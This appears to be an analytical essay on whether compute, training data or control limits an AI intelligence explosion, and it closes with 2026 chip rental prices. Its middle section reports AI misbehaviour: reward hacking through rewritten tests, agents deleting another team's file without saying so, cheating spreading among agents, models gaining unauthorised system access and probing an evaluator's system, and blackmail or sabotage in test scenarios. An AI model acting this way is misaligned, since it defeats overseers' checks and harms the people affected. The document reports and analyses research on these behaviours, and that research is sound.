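Davidson's equal weights also favour his side. Cunningham and colleagues say that when a company minimises its costs, an input's weight matches its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32-fold to less than 8-fold. This lower ceiling follows from Davidson's own elasticity and a reasonable guess about spending, though he would call it implausibly low.

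### Data for a model that has passed the experts

Automated researchers could also run short of good data. Davidson addressed this objection in his September 2026 Forethought paper on data. He isn't worried about quantity, since researchers can reuse data across experiments and better methods need less of it. Reed's point that most work leaves no usable record is also weaker for AI research, because a laboratory can record its own researchers and test its models on the research itself.

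Data quality is a bigger concern. Davidson expects progress to slow once, as the data pass the human-quality ceiling, which is the level of the best data that experts can supply. He adds that the data in many fields have already been approaching that ceiling. He finds it plausible that progress in those fields hasn't slowed, in which case the effect may be small.

The other difficulty comes from new techniques. Today's models learned how the transformer works from millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, rather than from the original paper. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such literature would exist. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, since models need training examples that use an idea in many different ways. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on techniques it invented itself. Davidson calls this a "paradigm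 tax".

A laboratory could make up for the shortage of training data on new techniques by having models write a large and varied literature on each one, or by finding training methods that need fewer examples. It could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones. Davidson would be surprised if all the problems with data together made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

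He is less confident about the period before an explosion. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement, and skills learned through RL still transfer poorly. Developers may have to build separate training material for most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay its automation. For progress before the end of 2028, that delay probably matters more than anything that would happen after it.

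### Is the handicap the same at every step?

Davidson argues that a lack of human data would delay an explosion but not stop it. His argument depends on the claim that this lack makes each advance harder by roughly the same amount, so if each advance would otherwise take less time than the one before, it still will.

Progress can still accelerate if a fixed supply of chips slows every advance by the same proportion. Suppose successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. But if they take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. The slowdown can therefore grow from one advance to the next and progress will still accelerate, as long as the slowdown grows more slowly than the advances would otherwise speed up.

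How fast the handicap from a fixed supply of chips can grow before it stops research from speeding up depends on the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Without that handicap, fully automated research speeds up if returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. If AI labour grows in line with efficiency and no effort is wasted on duplication, returns of 1.9 make each doubling of efficiency take 28% less time than the last. A handicap that grew by 39% per doubling would cancel this speed-up. With returns of 1.2, each doubling takes only 11% less time, so a handicap that grew by 12% per doubling would cancel it.

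The handicap may grow with each new technique. The first might resemble the transformer closely enough for the existing literature to help, but the fifth might not. Judging the work also gets harder as models surpass the people who could check it, and a model used to evaluate its successors may pass on its mistakes. But a training method that needs fewer examples would make every later technique easier to learn. Davidson expects laboratories to develop such methods, after which the handicap would disappear. Neither side has measurements, so treating the handicap as the same for every new technique is more a convenient assumption than a finding.

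A fixed delay would be worse than a proportional one. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If every advance needed a new run of that length, no advance could take less than three months, however good the researchers were. Laboratories might avoid this by improving the same model repeatedly after pre-training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would help.

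Davidson concedes more on compute than on data. Some improvements help only as training runs get larger, and he says that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve the estimated returns to research from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, which is too low for an explosion.

### Whether AI labour could grow fast enough

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research that AI has only partly automated. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. In the model, an intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks that still need people. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

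Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by comparing its growth, about 2.5-fold a year, with that of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. This gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. These figures give returns of 3.45.

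Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result.

The efficiency figure combines four estimates that differ greatly. The one based on falling prices for running models would give returns of about 1.4. Another, which counts only the training improvements that don't depend on scale, would give about 0.1. The price data come closer to measuring the cost of running AI researchers, which the model takes as an input, but they cover only a few open models over a short period.

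In this model, chips are used only to run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a fixed supply of chips would slow the testing of ideas. That is a large omission, because AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes automated, has a leading company using 35% of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10% to run the AI researchers. Experiments and AI researchers already compete for compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, although they think the share was probably still small.

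Other omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency at one task. The model also assumes that some tasks will always need people, so it doesn't cover fully automated research.

### How the forecasts change

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to accelerating by itself. They calculate that this would require each extra point on an index of AI capabilities to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 on this index. After a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points, its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, and the engineers probably overestimated the gain. Reaching the threshold would have required AI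 to make research about nine times as productive. But the gain per point appears to be rising, so the result describes the recent past better than the next two years.

Forecasts for the period after full automation depend heavily on which other inputs are scarce. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one. When Davidson allowed for a shortage of compute, he put the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40%, but he defined an explosion more strictly, as software improvements worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year.

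In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume the opposite, that compute is the only input that limits the search for better methods. An explosion is then impossible, and time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. Models would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, as the earlier trend suggested. The delay is longer for 80% reliability, at seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

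The dates are probably too late, because the forecast starts from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, and since 2023 it has doubled every four months or slightly more. The forecast also assumes that labour makes no difference, so it can't be used to judge whether plentiful AI labour would make up for slower growth in chips. It is more useful for estimating the delay if chips are what limits research. Even then, the two paths stay close until about 2028, so a slowdown in compute would mostly affect the years after that.

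## What control costs in computing power, time and capability

Automated researchers would need supervision, and the systems that supervise them run on the same scarce chips. Developers also need training data that teaches models to behave. If more compute and data could provide enough control, poor controllability would increase demand for those two inputs. It would be a separate limit only if adding more of them stopped helping.

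### What the 20% for monitoring refers to

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it expanded in August 2026 uses "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". The percentage applies only to the compute that runs the monitored models. A laboratory's chips also do a lot of other work, including pre-training and updating a model's parameters during RL. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) therefore overstates the amount when it describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

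OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. Since August 7 it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for any other purpose. If a laboratory uses 40% of its compute to run monitored models, monitoring adds 8% to the compute it needs. If its training compute grows fivefold a year, it makes up for that in about two and a half weeks. Even if all its compute went to running monitored models, the delay would be about six weeks, and it would not get longer each year unless the percentage added by monitoring rose.

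The percentage varies substantially by type of work. Only suspicious cases go to the AI systems that use the most compute, so monitoring a well-behaved model should take less compute. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will absorb the cost instead of charging customers, although the company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

Making a model easier to monitor can also take more compute. In an earlier study of chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more inference compute.

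That study found no meaningful loss of monitorability from RL at the scale used at the time, but more recent models are harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Using more compute to read a chain of thought can't reveal reasoning that the model never wrote down. To find that reasoning, developers have to inspect the model's internal activity, and nobody knows how well that will work on much stronger models.

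### Time spent on security and testing

Delays probably set OpenAI back more than monitoring did in 2026. It paused some of its training and also had to rebuild the systems in which its models run code. It says the rebuilding brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August OpenAI still hadn't moved many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment research first, which further delayed some of its other research.

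Much of this engineering only has to be done once, because the next model can use the same systems. Some of it will have to be redone, because a model that is better at finding security flaws needs stronger barriers.

Models that cheat also slow testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews transcripts by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated a model's score. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, this review delays results and can't always make them reliable. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example. If a company wants a test result before it releases a model, the review can delay the release even when the model turns out to be safe.

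### How a faulty grader teaches a model to cheat

In reinforcement learning, the grader is part of the training data because its scores determine what the model learns. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task in 5% of its honest attempts, but in 1% of all attempts it rewrites the test so that any program passes. The reward depends only on the test result, so every cheat earns full reward.

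In a simple form of RL, the developer keeps the attempts that earned a reward and trains the model to produce more like them. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are cheats that all earn a reward, and 495 of the 9,900 honest attempts also earn one, cheats make up about 17% of the examples the model learns from. If the model then cheats 17% of the time, cheats make up 80% of the rewarded attempts in the next round and 99% in the one after that.

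Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by the success rate of cheating divided by the success rate of honest work. Here cheating always succeeds and honest work succeeds 5% of the time, so the odds rise 20-fold. If honest work succeeded half the time, the odds would only double. Faulty graders therefore do the most harm on the hardest tasks. Laboratories want these tasks, and some will accept ones that a model solves only 2 or 3% of the time.

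Suppose honest work on a task succeeds 5% of the time. If the grader catches 90% of cheating, cheating still succeeds 10% of the time, so training favours it. The grader would have to catch more than 95% before training favoured honesty. Real training changes a model more gradually, and the model gets better at honest work along the way, but the difference between the two success rates still matters.

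Better graders would help more than extra compute, but they depend on people who can find the faults in a task, and such people are already scarce. An automatic monitor that penalises cheating is less reliable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites evidence that such penalties can teach a model to hide its cheating.

A bad grader can also make a model misbehave outside the task being graded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack in training could start misbehaving in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI reported some of the same effect outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), and published their code and data. A developer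 that leaves faulty tasks in its training collection may therefore have to retrain the model, even if customers would never give it similar tasks.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that training a model on synthetic documents alone changed how often it reward hacked. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in pre-training.

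### Which training data improves behaviour

Training on examples of good behaviour can improve how a model behaves, but adding more examples doesn't always help much. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put the models in fictional situations where an agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time, on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of conversations.

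| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

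The first set of examples helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test and the model behaved well in all of them. Adding explanations helped much more. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set with 1/28 as much text. They looked nothing like the test, since the user had the dilemma and the model had no tools that could do harm.

The advice also improved behaviour on a separate automated assessment, whereas examples that resembled the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Training a model on examples that resemble a test can therefore stop the test from revealing a problem that still exists.

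Most of the benefit came from having a model rewrite each draft answer in the advice to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefit of training on such documents survived later reinforcement learning.

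Producing three million tokens and training on them took almost no resources. Most of the effort went into finding out what to write, which took many rounds of trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misbehaviour mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. Adding more conversations of that kind would not have fixed the problem.

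Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models. In December 2026, seven months after their study, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

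The two accounts are compatible. Some training data changes a model's behaviour well beyond the situations in the examples, but developers can't yet predict which data will do so. They can estimate how much another 10,000 chips will reduce pre-training loss, but a new set of alignment examples may have a large effect or none.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to weak operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later analysis, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of such severe misalignment. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models and thought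 better training environments were responsible, but it also said that reducing reward hacking was getting harder.

Developers may be able to speed up the search for good alignment data by automating it. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude read the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models to avoid ten kinds of failure, such as deception and violations of privacy. It improved the scores on the benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. If the improvements carry over to real use, developers could use more compute to improve control. But Claude was working to improve those benchmarks, and *Teaching Claude Why* shows how a model can learn to pass a test without behaving better elsewhere.

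### Removing dangerous material

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

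The filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement in hacking score over the previous model. A model can probably work out many attacks from a general understanding of software, and a developer can't remove that understanding without ruining the model's ability to program. The loss also hurts legitimate users, because people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as attackers. The hacking score alone doesn't show how much the filtering affected other kinds of programming.

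Filtering matters most for models that anyone can download, since their developers can't monitor how people use them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has other options, such as limiting who can use the riskiest abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. Anthropic has studied a method that confines knowledge with both good and harmful uses to separate modules of a model. The developer can then switch a module on or off, so a trusted security team could use the knowledge while other users couldn't. If this works in frontier models, control would reduce capability less than filtering does.

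### How often models still cheat

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the results of tests on 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

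| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The last two figures and the Claude figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. It adds that downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

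Such large differences suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own cybersecurity tests. Every model it examined for cheating sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models were not consistently more or less likely to do so. In one case, AISI had made a task impossible by setting it up incorrectly. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert.

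Even the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table would be a problem for a company that runs many agents. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. Cheating may be rarer in everyday work, where fewer tasks offer a tempting shortcut.

Cheating may also be more common when agents work together. Vaid ran 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests for each problem was faulty, so only a program written to fool it could pass, and the instructions forbade writing one. An honest agent could either submit a correct program that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

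Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could see each other's programs and whether the system had accepted them. Once an accepted cheat appeared, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a different experiment, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if they had seen no earlier work. But when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules.

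Some protection required few resources. When one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others did the same, but only 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and two after a second warning. Once the system had accepted a cheat, warnings were much less effective, and 82% of agents cheated anyway. A faulty grader can therefore keep encouraging bad behaviour after training ends.

The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem was a programming task with a faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread quickly between agents, but not how often this happens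 in real companies. To find out, developers would have to test whole teams of agents, which takes more compute than testing one at a time.

### Whether competition will pay for control

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic situations and tries to provoke deception or sabotage. A separate model scores the results, which gives developers a measure to improve. Scores for misalignment fell sharply during 2025. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but not xAI.

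Gray Swan's results partly support him. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn a lot from agents that do long tasks for businesses. A customer whose agent deletes another team's files has good reason to switch suppliers. But developers also released models that cheated in more than half of their runs, so competition doesn't force every company to offer well-behaved models. Some customers may care more about price, or may not notice the cheating.

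The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He wants ways to use more compute to make models more honest, monitor them better and get them to follow users' intentions more closely. He doesn't expect one clever idea to solve the problem, or AI to solve it in time without help.

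Control would have to improve quickly just to keep up with the growing number of agents. Suppose the number of tasks that agents do grows 4.6-fold a year, as the world's capacity to run agents recently did. If the share of tasks in which they cheat halved every year, the number of cases of cheating would still more than double annually. To keep that number constant, the share would have to fall by 78% a year. The harm could grow even then, because AISI expects more capable models to find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and more damaging.

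Researchers at AI laboratories disagree mostly about what will happen when models become smarter than people. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But he thinks they are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

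The evidence suggests that controlling current models uses up compute, data and time rather than setting a separate limit on AI progress. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived users. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Developers already have the resources for that monitoring. They don't yet have a training method that reliably makes a model behave well in unfamiliar situations. If a much stronger model needed one, more chips would help only if they helped developers find it.

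Competition is also a poor way to fund the prevention of rare, severe harm, because the victims may not be customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, those companies had no say in how much OpenAI had spent on containment. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but won't come without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

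## What prices, budgets and delays in 2026 show

Of the three limits, only computing power has a public price. Several firms publish the hourly cost of renting an Nvidia chip, but most training data is traded in private deals, and there is no market for control of the models. Evidence about data and control therefore has to come from budgets, delays and attempts to get around a shortage.

### Chip rents before November

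Rents for older Nvidia chips rose, although in autumn 2025 most people in the industry expected them to fall as newer chips arrived. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. Its report *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives the price of an H100 on a one-year contract as $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%.

That rise understates the shortage, because many customers couldn't rent chips at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for a modest cluster of 64 H100 or H200 chips, half of the providers it asked had nothing left. By April, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some customers divided up their clusters and sublet the parts.

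The higher rents were partly due to a memory shortage rather than growing demand for AI, although either makes computing power scarcer. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices sharply, and some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters. Liu reports in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that many cloud providers passed the increases on to AI developers.

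Chip rents kept rising into the summer. In May, Nvidia's finance chief said that H100 rents had risen 20% in 2026 and A100 rents 15% (Duprey, 2026, *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*). The A100 dates from 2020, so customers were paying more for a six-year-old chip. In July the newsletter ARPU reported that Amazon had raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia chips by 20%.

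The indexes differ on how much rents rose in the autumn. The data firm Ornn tracks completed deals for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. According to a Chinese report, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), Ornn's price rose from $6.38 an hour to $8.92 in the three months to early December, while SemiAnalysis recorded only a modest increase. SemiAnalysis instead uses a weighted average that combines prices from clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contracts, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Providers rarely change their posted prices, so an average that includes them can lag behind completed deals.

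New model releases may explain some of the jumps in B200 prices. The investor Tunguz found that every major release since September 2025 came just before or during a price rise. But laboratories now release models so often that almost any rise would be close to a release.

### Rationing and fights over allocation

Chip rental prices only partly reflect conditions at the largest laboratories, because these laboratories get most of their chips through long contracts at agreed prices. A laboratory that runs short has to decide which of its own projects to cut.

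OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" and not pursuing some projects because it lacked compute. Tunguz, who quotes her, adds that Anthropic limited its newest model at the time to about 40 organisations. He attributes that limit to both capacity and security, so it doesn't show which constraint was tighter.

Google has more AI chips than any other company, but its researchers still competed for them. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal in October, reported that less than two years after the deal, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI.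 A Chinese article based largely on that report, 量子位's *硅谷AI现状：谁有算力谁是爹* (2026), adds that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move computing power to projects he thinks are important.

Disputes like these would happen at any company with a fixed budget, and Shazeer may have had other reasons to leave. The disputes show that good researchers had uses for more chips than they got, but not how much faster Gemini would have improved with those chips.

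Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is better evidence, because it shows what happened when a company got more compute. In May, Anthropic rented more than 220,000 Nvidia chips in SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and 量子位 reports that it raised the usage limits on Claude Code and its developer service in the same announcement. Customers could use the same models more, without any new data or method of control. This is close to a direct test, and it suggests that compute was the limit on wide use of Claude that spring.

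The search for chips also led to unusual workarounds. Anthropic and SpaceX are competitors, and their leaders had been hostile to each other. San Francisco Compute, which rents out other companies' data centres, sent an executive around the world to look for unused servers and took some from an old chicken house in rural America.

### The fall in November

Chip rents began to fall in the autumn, starting with the B300, the most advanced Blackwell chip. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a Taiwanese report, describes a late-November SemiAnalysis note to clients. According to the note, SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were paying. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, which are a generation older.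 Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has confirmed the report.

SemiAnalysis later found that contract prices for the B300 and the GB300, a version built into large racks, fell 10% in November. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that this was the first monthly fall on record for most contracts.

| Chip and type of price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |
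| B200, completed deals | Early September to early December 2026 | +40% |
| B200, completed deals | November peak to 24 November | −9% |
| H200, completed deals | November peak to 24 November | −16% |
| B300, completed deals | Mid-October peak to 24 November | −24% |
| B300 and GB300, contracts | October to November | −10% |
| Small Blackwell clusters, SpaceX's asking price | Reported in late November | −20% to −35% |

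Not all GPU rental prices kept falling. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200, H100 and H200 all became more expensive in the week to November 28.

Rents were still very high after the fall. 中财网 reports that a cloud company could recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months. At $8.92 an hour, nine months of constant use brings in about $59,000. Spread over five years, that cost would be only $1.34 an hour, before electricity, staff and interest. This calculation exaggerates the gap between rents and costs, because most chips are rented on long contracts for less than $8.92 and some stand idle. But the gap still suggests that there is no real surplus of chips, since competition in a surplus should push rents much closer to full cost.

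### Why rents fell

The best explanation for the November fall is more supply. For most of 2026, laboratories and the largest cloud companies had tied up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years, so few short leases were signed. Then three new sources of capacity appeared, according to SemiAnalysis findings in 华尔街见闻. Nvidia and its partners were preparing more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX was building as much as 3 gigawatts and planned to offer capacity on short leases. New US export rules had also left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to foreign customers, without a tenant.

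By SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb, 50 megawatts runs about 24,000 GB300 chips. The first and last of these sources could therefore supply around 430,000 chips, excluding SpaceX. Buyers could already reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027. In *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) quotes a JPMorgan forecast that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

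SemiAnalysis also says that prices fell as the number of deals rose. This suggests extra supply, since weaker demand usually lowers both. But the evidence is less decisive than usual, because there had been so few short leases before that almost any revival would have raised the number. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange rentals, so it has good information but also a reason to want a busy market.

Ageing explains less of the general fall in chip values. If it had caused the fall, the oldest chips should have lost the most value, but the newer B300 lost more than the H200. Anthropic may still have let the H200s go because newer chips produce tokens more cheaply, though its reason is unknown. The next generation of Nvidia chips, due in large numbers in 2027, could also make customers reluctant to sign long leases on any current chip.

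The 50,000 H200s are also a small part of what Anthropic uses. Epoch AI estimated that the company had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, before it rented Colossus 1. Renting the H200s for a year at the $5 per chip per hour that SpaceX now asks would cost about $2.2 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to compare them with newer chips even if it needed more compute overall.

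Credit became tighter. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported in October that lenders were increasingly afraid and exasperated. CoreWeave pays about 7% interest on most of its debt, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). The difference is at least $80 million a year on $1 billion of borrowing.

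Tight credit can lower chip rents for a while if indebted owners have to fill their data centres quickly. Over a longer period it should raise rents, because companies that can't borrow build less. Tight credit therefore doesn't explain cheap chips in late 2026 well, though it could plausibly make chips scarcer in 2028.

Weaker demand for computing power would count heavily against the view that compute is the limit. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared within weeks. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from early December, reports that some startups had rented too many servers and were quietly trying to pass them on. Drawing on the same report, Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, adds that one of the resellers was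 a well-known startup earning tens of millions of dollars a month from AI, and that developers were trying to cover the cost of chips that sat idle between training runs.

Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that growth in customers' spending also slowed sharply, even though they used far more tokens. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, along with cheap open models, had made tokens much cheaper. An economist at the payments company Ramp told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model could do much of the work.

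Chips can stay busy even when spending slows. If token prices halve and customers use 80% more tokens, they spend 10% less while the models produce 80% more. Parekh notes that B200 rents had risen 48% since late August while Anthropic's token prices had fallen 49%. A company that paid the new rents and charged the new prices would need 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip as before to cover its costs. Long contracts protect Anthropic from most of the rent increase, but the danger for chip owners is that customers may eventually refuse to pay such rents.

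Idle servers also don't necessarily mean that demand is weak. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, but some of its sites had no electricity for them. Electric power is the limit at those sites, and the chips are idle even though customers want them. Sales figures may also be misleading, because Nvidia has promised guarantees of up to $118 billion to support its cloud customers.

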